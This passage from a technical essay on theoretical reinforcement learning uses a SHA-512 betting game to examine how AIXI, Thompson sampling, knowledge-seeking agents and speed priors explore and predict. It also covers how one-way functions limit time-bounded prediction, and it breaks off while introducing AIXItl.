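The chronological mixture gives less weight to irregular environments. In one such environment, the reward equals the button until round $n$ and is reversed from then on. This hypothesis fits the first $n-1$ rounds as well as the ordinary rule, but its program has to contain $n$. This adds about $K(n)$ bits, so its weight is smaller by a factor of about $2^{K(n)}$.

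Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, proves a general bound of this kind for a single prediction. Let $\bar x_n$ be the wrong bit at position $n$, and let $Km(x_{1:n})$ be the length of the shortest program whose output begins with $x_{1:n}$. Then, for some constants $c_1,c_2>0$,

$$c_1\,2^{-K(n)}\;\le\;M(\bar x_n\mid x_{<n})\;\le\;c_2\,2^{\,2Km(x_{1:n})-K(n)}.$$

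To get the lower bound, we can put a few instructions in front of any program that prints $x_{<n}$. These instructions run the program until it has printed $n-1$ bits, then print the wrong bit, $\bar x_n$, and halt. They add $K(n)$ bits plus a constant, regardless of the program. $M(x_{<n}\bar x_n)$ is therefore at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}M(x_{<n})$. This holds for every sequence, including random ones.

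A sequence can first depart from $x$ at only one position, so the probabilities $M(x_{<n}\bar x_n)$ for different $n$ add up to at most 1. A program that prints $x$ can be used to approximate all of them from below, so each is at most a constant times $2^{Km-K(n)}$. Dividing by $M(x_{<n})$, which is at least $2^{-Km}$, gives the upper bound.

On a sequence of ones, $Km$ stays below a constant, so after $n$ ones, $M$'s probability that the next bit is a 0 is $2^{-K(n)}$ up to a constant factor. Hutter bounds $K(n)$ by about $\log_2 n+2\log_2\log_2 n$, and for most $n$ it is at least $\log_2 n$. For a typical $n$ near one million, $K(n)$ is between about 20 and 29 bits, so the probability of a 0, ignoring the constant factor, is between one in a million and one in 400 million. But 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, which takes only about 9 bits to describe, so the probability of a 0 there is about one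 in 370.

If the ones stand for sunrises, $M$ gives a much higher probability to the sun failing to rise on day $2^{20}$ than on an ordinary day. Hutter admits that this looks odd but not that it is absurd, since people expected software failures on 1 January 2000 for a similar reason. He adds that we often don't know when a sequence started, and that averaging over possible starting points smooths out these peaks in probability.

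These figures also apply to AIXI in the SHA-512 game if we compare the ordinary rule directly with the rule that reverses in round $n$, because both have the same log loss on the strings and it cancels. Hutter's upper bound would be useless for whole percepts here, because each round adds 256 incompressible bits to $Km$. Suppose AIXI has tried both buttons often enough to learn the ordinary rule. In round 1,048,576, the reversal has about 1/370 of the weight, so pressing 1 has an expected reward of about 99.7 cents and pressing 0 about 0.3 cents. In a typical round near one million, the expected reward from pressing 0 is less than a ten-thousandth of a cent.

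An unusual universal machine could give reversals more weight. But the values of $2^{-K(n)}$ add up to at most 1, so even if the machine multiplied the weight of every reversal by 1,000, there could be at most 1,000 rounds in which a reversal was as likely as the ordinary rule. AIXI also has no reason to press 0 just to check whether the rule has reversed, since pressing 1 tests this equally well.

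A hypothesis can avoid the $K(n)$ complexity penalty by identifying a round through the agent's own presses. The rule "all rewards stop after the first press of 0" contains no round number, so its program is equally short whether that press comes in round 5 or round 5,000,000. An agent that never presses 0 gets no evidence against this rule.

### Penalties that AIXI never tests

AIXI has no separate drive to explore. It tries an action to gain information only if doing so raises its expected reward under $\xi$, which includes any reward it expects from using that information in later choices.

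Suppose AIXI has been pressing 1 in odd rounds and 0 in even rounds, and $T$ rounds remain. Hypotheses with a share $p$ of the posterior weight predict that pressing 1 in an even round would end all rewards. The others predict that each press of 1 earns a dollar. Continuing to alternate earns $T/2$ dollars under both groups of hypotheses, whereas pressing 1 every time has an expected reward of $(1-p)T$ dollars. AIXI will therefore press 1 every time if $p$ is below one half and keep alternating if $p$ is above one half. If $p$ is 0.6, AIXI keeps alternating, and $p$ stays at 0.6 because both groups predict the same percepts as long as it does so.

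Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that $p$ can be as close to 1 as we like in a mixture that is still universal. They call this a dogmatic prior, and it is the mixture described earlier that makes AIXI imitate a computable policy $\pi$. The environments that stop all rewards after a deviation from $\pi$ combine into a single environment $\nu$, which matches the original mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. The new mixture is

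$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

$\nu$'s share stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ as long as AIXI follows $\pi$. If the total discounted reward is scaled so that the most AIXI can get from any point on is 1, a deviation gives nothing under $\nu$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same expected value under $\xi'$ as under $\xi$. If that value is above $\varepsilon$, AIXI follows $\pi$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, $\nu$'s share is about 99%, and AIXI won't deviate as long as it expects more than 1% of the maximum reward from following $\pi$.

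In the SHA-512 game, a policy $\pi$ that always presses 0 earns nothing, so AIXI eventually tries 1. It then receives a dollar, which contradicts $\nu$ and eliminates it from the mixture after a single trial. If $\pi$ always presses 1, the dogmatic prior makes AIXI play perfectly.

Leike and Hutter prove that for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps, every policy, computable or not, is uniquely best under some universal mixture. Under another mixture, the indifference prior, all policies are equally good. Its universal machine reads the first $m$ bits of each program as a mask and flips the agent's $k$-th action whenever the $k$-th bit of the mask is 1. Since all masks are equally likely, the percepts' probabilities do not depend on the agent's actions.

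Both constructions use contrived machines. Leike and Hutter call the indifference machine unnatural because it has no program of $m$ bits or fewer, and note that it would make Solomonoff induction equally useless for the first $m$ predictions. On a more ordinary machine, the program that punishes a deviation might be 50 bits longer than the ordinary rule, so its share of the weight would be about $2^{-50}$, too small to stop AIXI from deviating. Other programs of similar length would give a bonus for deviating.

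A bad choice of universal machine causes only a limited number of extra prediction errors, because each error is evidence against the hypotheses that caused it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no such guarantee, because a hypothesis that predicts a penalty for some action keeps its weight if AIXI never takes that action. Nobody has established which universal machines count as natural.

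Hutter conjectured that AIXI's average performance would approach the best possible in every computable environment. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 by showing that, for any fixed prior, AIXI stops exploring too early in some computable environments. His result does not imply that the SHA-512 game is one of them.

### Random trials

The simplest way to guarantee exploration is to make the agent press a random button from time to time. *A problem with resource-bounded Solomonoff induction and unpredictable environments*, a post on LessWrong, suggests doing so with probability $1/(i+1)$ in round $i$, counting from $i=0$. The expected number of random presses in $N$ rounds is

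$$1+\frac12+\frac13+\dots+\frac1N\;\approx\;\ln N+0.58,$$

which is about 14 for a million rounds. Half of these are presses of 0, so an agent that otherwise always presses 1 in the SHA-512 game loses about seven dollars out of a million.

The expected number of exploratory trials grows without limit, so the agent never permanently stops exploring, but the trials become extremely rare. It takes about $10^{43}$ rounds to reach an expected total of 100. The post uses this schedule so that an agent can eventually learn the rewards of actions it would not otherwise choose. However, the time-limited agent it describes fails for a reason that more trials do not remove.

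A single random press of 1 refutes $\nu$ in the SHA-512 game, but it would not be enough in a game that gives a reward only after ten presses of 1 in a row. If the agent otherwise presses 0, the chance of such a run starting in round $i$ is at most about $i^{-10}$. These chances have a finite sum, and nearly all of it comes from the first few rounds, so the agent will probably never see the reward. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) notes that an agent has to explore infinitely often and for long stretches to approach the best possible performance in every environment of a broad class.

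### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling explores in longer stretches. The agent draws one hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its current share of the mixture, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis as if it were true. After a while it draws again, using the updated shares.

In Leike and colleagues' version, the agent keeps each policy for one effective horizon, the number of steps after which the remaining discounted rewards make up less than a fraction $\varepsilon_t$ of the total. If each reward counts 1% less than the one before and $\varepsilon_t=0.01$, the horizon is 459 steps. As $\varepsilon_t$ shrinks to zero over time, the agent plans further and further ahead.

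Under Thompson sampling, the chance that the agent tries an action depends on the weight of the hypotheses that recommend it, not on the action's expected reward. Take the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and the alternating policy, and suppose that nearly all of the 1% outside $\nu$ belongs to the ordinary reward rule. A Thompson sampling agent draws the ordinary rule about once in a hundred draws, and when it does, it presses 1 in every round for one effective horizon. The first dollar in an even round refutes $\nu$, whereas AIXI with the same mixture would never have discovered that $\nu$ is false.

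Leike and colleagues prove that, if the true environment $\mu$ is one of countably many hypotheses, the expected difference between the best possible value and the value of Thompson sampling tends to zero. The proof begins by showing that hypotheses that keep an appreciable share of the posterior probability come to agree on what will happen under the agent's own, partly random policy. Because that policy has a positive probability of following the best plan for any one of these hypotheses, they must also nearly agree on the results of each of those plans.

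If the agent draws hypothesis $\rho$, it follows the best plan for $\rho$. That plan is worth nearly as much in the true environment $\mu$ as in $\rho$. In $\rho$, it is at least as good as the best plan for $\mu$, which is also worth nearly the same in both environments. The agent's plan is therefore nearly as good in $\mu$ as the best one. The share of $\mu$ doesn't tend to zero, so the argument always includes $\mu$.

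The theorem gives no rate of convergence and allows occasional bad draws forever. It also compares the agent only with what is still possible after its past actions. An agent that has entered a trap from which no policy can escape therefore satisfies the criterion, because no other policy could do better from there. Leike and colleagues prove that the total loss grows more slowly than the number of rounds by adding a condition that the agent can recover from its mistakes.

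The SHA-512 game contains no traps, because each reward depends only on the current press. Thompson sampling also presses 1 whether it draws the hash hypothesis or the random-strings hypothesis.

### Surprise and information gain

An agent can also seek knowledge for its own sake. The agents Orseau introduced in 2011 receive no reward from the environment and instead value percepts to which their mixture assigns a low probability. One measure of this surprise is $-\log_2\xi(e)$, the mixture's log loss on a percept $e$.

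In a deterministic environment, surprise is a good measure of learning. If every hypothesis predicts a single percept with certainty, an unexpected percept always eliminates hypotheses that held a large share of the probability. According to *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015), agents that seek surprise eventually act optimally by their own standard in all deterministic computable environments.

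However, noise is also surprising, and learning never makes it less so. In *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Orseau says that his 2011 agent might stare at a detuned television forever. *AIXIjs* describes the same weakness in a second version of the agent, which measures surprise by $-\xi(e)$ instead of the logarithm.

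Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013), in *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, replace surprise with information gain, the amount by which a percept changes the weights of the hypotheses. *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2017) gives its expected value as

$$\sum_\nu w_\nu\,\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi),$$

where $w_\nu$ is the current share of $\nu$ and $\mathrm{KL}(\nu\,\|\,\xi)$ is the extra log loss that $\xi$ would have on the next percept, on average, if $\nu$ were true. If $\nu$ predicts a percept with certainty, its own loss is zero and the extra loss is simply $-\log_2\xi(e)$. Expected information gain and expected surprise are therefore equal when all hypotheses are deterministic.

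Surprise and information gain differ when a hypothesis predicts noise. Suppose a coin is either fair or lands on 1 three times in four, and each hypothesis has a prior probability of one half. The first toss has an expected surprise of about 0.95 bits but an expected information gain of only 0.05 bits. The expected information gain from all tosses together is at most one bit, because there are only two equally likely hypotheses to distinguish. If the coin is fair, a million tosses produce about a million bits of surprise.

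In the SHA-512 game, a mixture that has learned the hash rule still has a log loss of 256 bits per round. With unrelated random strings the loss would be 768 bits, so an agent that values surprise would prefer the random strings. If pressing 1 switched the strings off, the agent would keep pressing 0 to see more. Information gain from the strings ends once the weights have settled, which happens soon after round 20 in the earlier example.

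Orseau and colleagues prove that their agent learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take, and that it avoids traps it cannot escape. But by itself the agent does not value the dollar, so once it knows what both buttons do, it has no reason to prefer button 1.

*Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* describes BayesExp, an algorithm that combines seeking reward with seeking information. The agent normally maximises expected reward, as AIXI does, but when the expected information gain exceeds a threshold, it seeks information for one effective horizon instead. The threshold falls towards zero over time, and the agent's average performance approaches the best possible.

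With the dogmatic prior at $\varepsilon=0.01$, deviating from $\pi$ in the SHA-512 game would reveal whether $\nu$ is true, an expected information gain of about 0.08 bits. If there is nothing else to learn, BayesExp will deviate once its threshold falls below 0.08 bits, even though $\nu$ still has 99% of the weight and predicts that deviating will end all rewards.

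## What a time limit does to the prediction of hashed data

All the predictors described so far have unlimited computing time, so they can learn a hash function like any other computable rule. A predictor with a time limit can have the rule and still do no better than chance, because using the rule would require a search it can't finish in time.

### Pseudorandom generators and the next-bit test

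A pseudorandom generator is a fast program that expands a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer string that no fast test can distinguish from coin tosses. Levin notes in *One Way Functions and Pseudorandom Generators* that discovering that the output has a short description may take an unrealistic amount of time, for example because it requires an exhaustive search for the seed.

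Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give the exact definition. Let $G$ expand a random $k$-bit seed $s$ into $n$ bits, let $u$ be $n$ coin tosses, and let $D$ be a test that outputs 0 or 1. $G$ is a pseudorandom generator if every polynomial-time test satisfies

$$\big|\Pr[D(G(s))=1]-\Pr[D(u)=1]\big|\le\varepsilon(k),$$

where $\varepsilon(k)$ is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than $1/k^c$ for every $c$. The test may use extra data of polynomial length, which can depend on $k$ but not on the seed.

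Manuel Blum and Silvio Micali described the first such generators in 1982, assuming that the function $a^x \bmod b$ is one-way. Andrew Yao showed in the same year that any one-way permutation is enough, and later work extended this to any one-way function. Yao also proved that a generator passes every fast test if it passes the next-bit test, in which a predictor sees the first bits of the output and guesses the next one. A generator passes the next-bit test if no fast predictor is right noticeably more than half the time at any position.

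To see why, suppose a test accepts a generator's million-bit outputs with a probability 0.01 higher than for coin tosses. Replacing the output's bits with coin tosses one at a time, starting from the end, lowers the acceptance probability by 0.01 in total, so at least one of the million replacements lowers it by $10^{-8}$ or more. A predictor for the bit at that position can guess it with a coin toss, fill in the later bits with coin tosses, and run the test. It keeps the guess if the test accepts and reverses it otherwise. The result is correct with probability at least $1/2+10^{-8}$. For an output of $n$ bits, the advantage shrinks by a factor of $n$, but $n$ is at most a polynomial in $k$, so a non-negligible advantage remains non-negligible.

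### A 256-bit seed and a million bits

The source described earlier hashes a secret 256-bit string, which is its seed, together with a counter. If the rest of the program is 10,000 bits long, the program with the right secret has weight $2^{-10{,}256}$ in $M$. That program predicts every bit correctly, so $M$'s total log loss is at most 10,256 bits, ignoring constants.

Nearly all of that loss comes early. If the fair coin has a weight of $2^{-10}$, it starts with $2^{10,246}$ times the weight of the program with the right secret, and this ratio halves with each bit of output. Until the two weights are equal, $M$ may do no better than the coin. Soon afterwards $M$ predicts with near certainty, so the remaining 990,000 bits add almost nothing to its loss.

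A fast predictor that does not know the secret loses about a million bits. If it gives probability $p$ to the actual bit, it saves $1+\log_2 p$ bits compared with a fair coin, which is at most $(2p-1)/\ln 2$. An expected loss of 999,000 bits would mean saving an average of 0.001 bits per prediction, so $p$ would have to average at least 0.50035. Randomly guessing each bit according to the predictor's probabilities would then be right at least 50.035% of the time, and nobody knows a fast method that predicts SHA-512 output this well.

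It is easy to check one candidate for the secret by hashing it with the first counter value and comparing the result with the data. But there are $2^{256}$ candidates, and a machine that checked $10^{18}$ per second would need about $10^{51}$ years to try them all. Finzi and colleagues conclude that randomness depends on the observer's computing power. They count hashes and randomly generated keys among the data from which a time-limited observer can learn almost nothing.

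### Limits on hypotheses and limits on predictors

Suppose each hypothesis in a mixture has one second to print the million bits. The program with the right secret computes only about 2,000 hashes, so it easily meets the limit, and so do the programs with other secrets. The mixture therefore loses at most about 10,256 bits, just as $M$ does. But computing the mixture's predictions directly requires running $2^{256}$ programs. If the one-second limit applies to the whole predictor, it cannot run them all and loses about a million bits.

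In the hash betting game, each hypothesis in the mixture runs in quadratic time. AIXItl limits both the length and the running time of its programs, which also limits its own running time.

What a time limit on each hypothesis means depends on whether the hypothesis is a sampler or a forecaster. A sampler turns coin tosses into data, and a forecaster reads the data so far and computes a probability for the next bit. Any fast forecaster can be turned into a fast sampler by drawing each bit with the computed probability. Turning a sampler into a forecaster can be much harder, since the forecaster may have to add up the probabilities of all the sequences of coin tosses that could have produced the data. *No Better Ways to Generate Hard NP Instances* (Impagliazzo and Levin, 1990) points out that a fast program can sample from distributions whose probabilities may be infeasible to compute or even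 approximate.

### Fixed secrets and fresh inputs

With one fixed secret, the difference between samplers and forecasters does not matter. A hypothesis can contain the secret, which adds 256 bits to its length, and then predict any number of hashes quickly. It is hard to find that hypothesis among all the others.

If the source instead generates a new input $s$ from 256 coin tosses in each round and outputs $s$ before its hash $h$, the forecaster doesn't need to search. It loses 256 bits on $s$, then computes $h$ in microseconds and loses nothing on $h$.

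The SHA-512 game shows $h$ first and $s$ afterwards. A fast sampler is still easy to write, because it can choose $s$ at random, compute $h$, and print the two in either order. But to predict $s$ from $h$, a fast forecaster would have to invert SHA-512, and inverting it in one round would not help in the next. Without inversion, the forecaster loses about 512 bits on $h$ and 256 on $s$ each round, as if they were unrelated random strings.

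The forecaster can predict the last few bits of $s$ in each round. After 236 bits of $s$ have appeared, only about a million candidates remain, and hashing them all reveals the last 20 bits. With a trillion hashes, it could predict the last 40 bits. Once all of $s$ is visible, a single hash confirms that it matches $h$. A time-limited predictor can therefore verify the hash rule in every past round but cannot use it to predict most of the next $s$. It can still predict the reward, which depends only on the button.

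Under Shannon entropy and Kolmogorov complexity, the total information in two strings doesn't depend on their order. Finzi and colleagues argue that this result is misleading for observers with limited time, and mention that language models learn English text better from left to right than in reverse.

### Speed priors

Jürgen Schmidhuber's speed prior, from 2002, reduces the weight of slow programs instead of excluding them. It is based on a procedure called FAST. In phase $i$ of FAST, every program $p$ of at most $i$ bits runs for $2^{i-\ell(p)}$ steps, so a program that needs $t$ steps to print $x$ first prints it in about phase $\ell(p)+\log_2 t$. The program's contribution to the prior is about $2^{-\ell(p)} \cdot 2^{-(\ell(p)+\log_2 t)} = 2^{-2\ell(p)}/t$, so each bit of program length counts twice.

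Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, introduce a variant, $S_{Kt}$, that counts each bit only once. Up to a constant factor for Schmidhuber's prior, $S_{\rm Fast}$, the two are

$$S_{Kt}(x)=\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},\qquad S_{\rm Fast}(x)\approx\sum_{p\to x}\frac{2^{-2\ell(p)}}{t(p,x)},$$

where the sums include every program $p$ whose output begins with $x$, and $t(p,x)$ is the number of steps it takes to print $x$.

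Doubling the running time adds only one bit to a program's time penalty. If a program with the fixed secret prints a million bits in a billion steps, its time penalty is 30 bits. The log loss is then at most 10,286 bits for $S_{Kt}$ and at most about 20,542 bits for $S_{\rm Fast}$.

For fresh inputs, the program reads the bits of each $s$ from its own input. Over $n$ rounds it reads $10{,}000+256n$ bits, and the time penalty adds $\log_2 t$. The order of $h$ and $s$ makes no difference, since a program that has already read $s$ can print $h$ first just as quickly. None of these programs spends time inverting a hash. Like $M$, $S_{Kt}$ learns to predict $s$ from $h$, because its sum includes a program for every possible $s$.

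| Data over $n$ rounds | Log loss of $M$ | Log loss of $S_{Kt}$ | Log loss of a fast forecaster that knows SHA-512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hashes of a fixed secret and a counter | at most 10,256 | at most $10{,}256+\log_2 t$ | about $512n$ |
| Fresh input, then its hash | at most $10{,}000+256n$ | at most $10{,}000+256n+\log_2 t$ | about $256n$ |
| Hash, then its fresh input | at most $10{,}000+256n$ | at most $10{,}000+256n+\log_2 t$ | about $768n$ |

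Even a source that inverts hashes incurs the time penalty only once. For example, the data might list the first string that hashes to 1, the first that hashes to 2, and so on up to 1,000. A program that searches for these strings must compute on the order of $2^{512}$ hashes to find each one. The time penalty for the whole list is about 512 bits for the search, 10 for the thousand entries and perhaps another dozen for the steps in each hash. If the program is 10,000 bits long, the total is about 10,500 bits. A fast program that contains the list would need about 512,000 bits, so $S_{Kt}$ favours the slow program.

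Filan and colleagues prove a loss bound for sources whose probabilities a polynomial-time program can estimate to within a constant factor. Let $L$ be the expected number of errors over $n$ steps by a predictor that knows the source. A predictor based on $S_{Kt}$ makes at most $2D+2\sqrt{LD}$ more errors in expectation, where $D$ grows like $\log n$. For a deterministic source, $L$ is zero, so the $S_{Kt}$ predictor's errors grow at most logarithmically with $n$.

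$S_{\rm Fast}$ has the same guarantee for deterministic sources, but whether it predicts random ones well is an open question. Its log loss on an incompressible sequence is about 2 bits per observed bit, twice the loss from giving each bit probability 1/2, because program length counts double. This high loss does not settle the question, since the predictor could still rank the possible next bits correctly.

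The known algorithms for computing the two speed priors take exponential time for $S_{\rm Fast}$ and doubly exponential time for $S_{Kt}$. Filan and colleagues use a time-limited version of Putnam's diagonal argument to show that polynomial time is not enough for either. If a polynomial-time program could approximate $S_{Kt}$ to within a fixed relative error below 1, the sequence built by always choosing the less likely bit could also be computed in polynomial time. The predictor would then have to make at most logarithmically many errors on that sequence, yet it would be wrong at every step.

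Approximating $S_{\rm Fast}$ takes only polynomial time on any one sequence that a program prints in polynomial time, such as the hashes of a fixed secret. But the bound on the running time includes a factor of $2^{2\ell(p)}$, which is $2^{20{,}512}$ in the example. This factor counts as a constant in the theorem because the secret does not get longer as the sequence grows.

In 1989, Vladimir Vovk constructed a predictor that runs in polynomial time, but the user must choose a time limit for the hypotheses in advance. It learns sources whose descriptions need only about $\log n$ bits for the first $n$ observations. For a million observations, $\log_2 n$ is about 20, so such a predictor could find a 20-bit secret by trying every possible value, but not a 256-bit one.

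### Universal extrapolation and one-way functions

These limitations of particular priors do not rule out a cleverer way to predict every fast source. Impagliazzo and Levin write that such "universal extrapolation is possible precisely when cryptography is not." The theorems concern functions whose input lengths grow without limit, and none proves that SHA-512 is hard to invert.

Let $M^T(x)$ be the probability that a universal machine fed coin tosses prints a string that begins with $x$ within $T$ steps. Impagliazzo and Levin claim that one-way functions do not exist if and only if some fast randomised algorithm can estimate $M^T$. The algorithm must estimate $M^T(y)$ to within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ for all but a fraction of about $\varepsilon$ of the strings $y$ drawn from any unknown distribution that a program can sample in time $T$. It may therefore fail on rare strings. Its running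 time may grow polynomially with $T$, the length of $y$ and $1/\varepsilon$. The ratio of two such estimates gives a probability for the next bit.

If one-way functions exist, so do pseudorandom generators, and no fast predictor can extrapolate their outputs. For the converse, Impagliazzo and Levin estimate $M^T(x)$ by using an inversion algorithm. Suppose $M^T(x)=2^{-k}$. Then one in $2^k$ sequences of coin tosses makes the machine print $x$. The inversion algorithm searches for such a sequence among $2^j$ sequences that are spread out at random. It will probably fail if $j$ is well below $k$, because the selection contains no such sequence, and succeed if $j$ is well above $k$. The smallest $j$ at which it succeeds therefore approximates $k$.

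A memory limit does not create the same obstacle. Impagliazzo and Levin note that a probabilistic algorithm can compute the version of $M$ for programs with limited memory using about as much memory as those programs are allowed, though this may take exponential time.

The 2026 paper *Non-Trivial Zero-Knowledge Implies One-Way Functions* describes extrapolation as the recovery of coin tosses. A fast sampler turns an input and some coin tosses into an output. An extrapolator sees the input and the output, and must return coin tosses with almost the same distribution as those that produced the output. One-way functions do not exist if and only if every fast sampler has a fast extrapolator that works for infinitely many input lengths. If the sampler chooses $s$ by coin tosses and outputs its hash, extrapolation means finding a preimage of that hash.

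### Measuring complexity within a time limit

Measuring how far fast programs can compress a string is just as hard. Let $K^t(x)$ be the length of the shortest program that prints $x$ within $t(n)$ steps, where $n$ is the length of $x$. Liu and Pass proved that, for every polynomial $t(n)\ge(1+\varepsilon)n$ with $\varepsilon>0$, one-way functions exist if and only if $K^t$ is hard to compute. "Hard" here means that, for some polynomial $p$, no fast randomised algorithm computes $K^t$ correctly on more than a fraction $1-1/p(n)$ of all $n$-bit strings.

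This statement concerns exact values on uniformly random strings. Nearly all such strings are incompressible, so the answer $n$ is almost always within a few bits of the true value. Impagliazzo and Levin's claim instead concerns approximate probabilities and covers every distribution that a fast program can sample.

This theory also has an equivalent of the difference between showing an input before its hash and showing it after. Without a time limit, the Kolmogorov complexity of a pair of strings equals, up to a small error, the complexity of either string plus that of the other string given that one. Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira (2026), in *Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity*, note that this symmetry of information does not hold in general when programs have a time limit.

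Under a time limit, the total number of bits needed to describe a 256-bit string $s$ and its SHA-512 hash $h$ can depend on which is described first. Ignoring the length of the program for SHA-512, describing $s$ first takes 256 bits, and $h$ then takes none because a fast program can compute it from $s$. Describing $h$ first also takes 256 bits, because a program can contain $s$ and print only its hash. But a fast program that receives $h$ cannot use it to find $s$, so describing $s$ takes another 256 bits, for a total of 512.

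*A Duality Between One-Way Functions and Average-Case Symmetry of Information* (Hirahara, Ilango and colleagues, 2023) proves that one-way functions exist if and only if a time-bounded form of symmetry of information fails on average. Its measure of complexity gives programs access to public random bits. *Optimal Coding for Randomized Kolmogorov Complexity* (2024) extends the equivalence to a measure without them.

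### Prediction in a world without one-way functions

Pessiland is Russell Impagliazzo's name for a possible world in which typical instances of some problems with easily checked solutions are hard to solve, yet no one-way functions exist. Nobody has ruled out that we live in it. *Learning in Pessiland via Inductive Inference* (Hirahara and Nanashima, 2023) shows that prediction would at least work well in such a world. It also gives the first written proof of Impagliazzo and Levin's claim, whose details the 1990 paper had left for a later version.

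Their equivalence concerns infinitely-often one-way functions, which are hard to invert for infinitely many input lengths but not necessarily for all. If none exist, a single fast algorithm learns every fast source whose hidden starting state comes from a distribution that a fast program can sample. With a hidden state of $d$ bits, it needs on the order of $d/(\varepsilon^2\delta)$ observations. At a randomly chosen position among these, its predicted distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, in total variation distance, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $d=10{,}256$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, this is about 10 million observations, ignoring constants. Conversely, if such an algorithm exists, infinitely-often one-way functions do not.

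The proof uses dominance, as the proof of Solomonoff's theorem does. Let $Q^t$ be the distribution of the output of a universal machine after $t$ steps on random input. For any fast source with a $d$-bit description, $Q^t$ gives every string at least about $2^{-O(d)}$ times the probability that the source gives it. The total expected extra log loss is therefore at most proportional to $d$, and the average over $m$ observations shrinks like $d/m$. The remaining step is to sample from $Q^t$ given the observations so far, which requires inversion.

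The algorithm's speed depends on the computational depth of the observations,

$$\mathrm{cd}^t(x)=-\log_2 Q^t(x)-K(x),$$

which measures how much more compressible $x$ would be without a time limit. The running time grows exponentially with this depth. The list of first preimages of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 is an example of a very deep string, as far as anyone knows, because a slow program can print it from about 10,000 bits but a fast one needs about 512,000. Fast sources almost never print anything like it. The chance that a source running in time polynomially smaller than $t$ produces a string deeper than $k$ bits is at most $2^{-k}$ times $t$, up to a constant factor.

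The hashes of a randomly chosen secret have little depth, since a program that contains the secret prints them quickly. In Pessiland, the algorithm would therefore predict them efficiently for nearly all secrets.

### Results for every source

An algorithm that works on average may still fail for a particular source with a deep description. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025), in *Complexity-Theoretic Universal Inductive Inference*, remove this exception under a stronger assumption. They assume that a fast randomised algorithm, given any string $x$ of length $n$, can estimate its complexity as a number between $K(x)$ and $K^t(x)+O(\log n)$, with high probability over the algorithm's own coin tosses. The existence of such an algorithm would rule out one-way functions, but the absence of one-way functions is not known to imply that such an algorithm exists.

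Under this assumption, one algorithm predicts every source that runs in time $t$, again at most positions rather than all. If each symbol has $n$ bits and the source's description has $d$ bits, the algorithm needs about $d\,n^2\varepsilon^{-6}\delta^{-5}$ symbols, up to logarithmic factors, and its running time is polynomial in $t$. A second algorithm needs only on the order of $d\,\varepsilon^{-2}\delta^{-1}$ symbols, but it must be given the length of the sequence and takes time $t^{O(1/\delta)}$. For $d=10{,}256$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, the first algorithm needs about $10^{15}n^2$ symbols and the second about $10^7$.

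*Learning with Simulators* (2026) uses only approximate samples from the time-bounded universal distribution, which avoids computing its probabilities. Sampling is easy because it only requires running a random program for a limited number of steps. The hard step in Hirahara and Nanashima's 2023 method is sampling a continuation of a given history, and their proof of that step assumes that one-way functions do not exist.

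Hirahara and Nanashima's 2025 paper also proves an equivalence between prediction and compression without relying on any unproven assumption. The compression scheme divides a sequence of $N$ bits into blocks of constant length and encodes each block with a fast program that can read all the earlier blocks. Efficient next-bit prediction is possible to any constant accuracy, at all but an arbitrarily small constant fraction of positions, if and only if the expected total code length can come within $\varepsilon N$ of the source's entropy for every constant $\varepsilon>0$.

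Suppose the source uses a family of hash functions whose lengths grow with $N$, with hashes twice as long as their inputs. If each fresh input of $L$ bits comes before its hash, the input takes $L$ bits to encode and the hash takes almost none, which matches the entropy of $L$ bits per round. If the hash comes first and looks random to fast programs, and the input remains unpredictable given the hash, the code needs about $3L$ bits per round. In that case, no efficient predictor can succeed on the sequence as a whole.

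The same theorem gives a specific family of polynomial-time predictors, one of which succeeds whenever any efficient predictor does. These predictors run random programs that can read the earlier blocks, keep the programs whose output matches the current block so far, and base their predictions on what those programs print next. The blocks have constant length, so a random program matches often enough for this to take polynomial time. Hirahara and Nanashima warn that the constant factor may make the method too slow in practice. According to Goldberg and colleagues, the very general learning problems in this theory have no efficient algorithms if cryptographic conjectures hold, but more restricted problems are more likely to have them.

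## AIXItl and a hash it cannot check in time

AIXItl is Hutter's computable version of AIXI. It evaluates actions using the same mixture $\xi$ as AIXI, which includes hypotheses of any length and running time. Its limits on length and running time apply to the programs that choose the actions, and each of these programs needs a proof that it never overestimates its own future reward. *How to make AIXI-tl incapable of learning* argues that this requirement can make AIXItl press the worthless button in the SHA-512 game, however many rounds it has played.

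### How AIXItl chooses an action

Hutter first considers a simpler design that keeps AIXI's formula but limits the hypotheses to $l$ bits and $t$ steps. Choosing an action then takes on the order of $|\mathcal Y|^h|\mathcal X|^h\,2^l\,t$ steps, where $|\mathcal Y|$ is the number of possible actions, $|\mathcal X|$ the number of possible percepts, and $h$ the number of cycles the agent plans ahead. He rejects this design because it performs only as well as the best agent that searches every possible future by brute force, and such an agent plays chess very badly in a reasonable time.

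AIXItl instead runs every short program that chooses actions and follows whichever promises the most. In cycle $k$, a program $p$ reads the history and outputs an action and a number $w_k$, its claim about the reward it will collect from then on. Since any program could win with an inflated claim, Hutter admits only valid programs, which satisfy

$$w_k\;\le\;V_k^p=\sum_{q}2^{-\ell(q)}\,(r_k+\dots+r_m)$$

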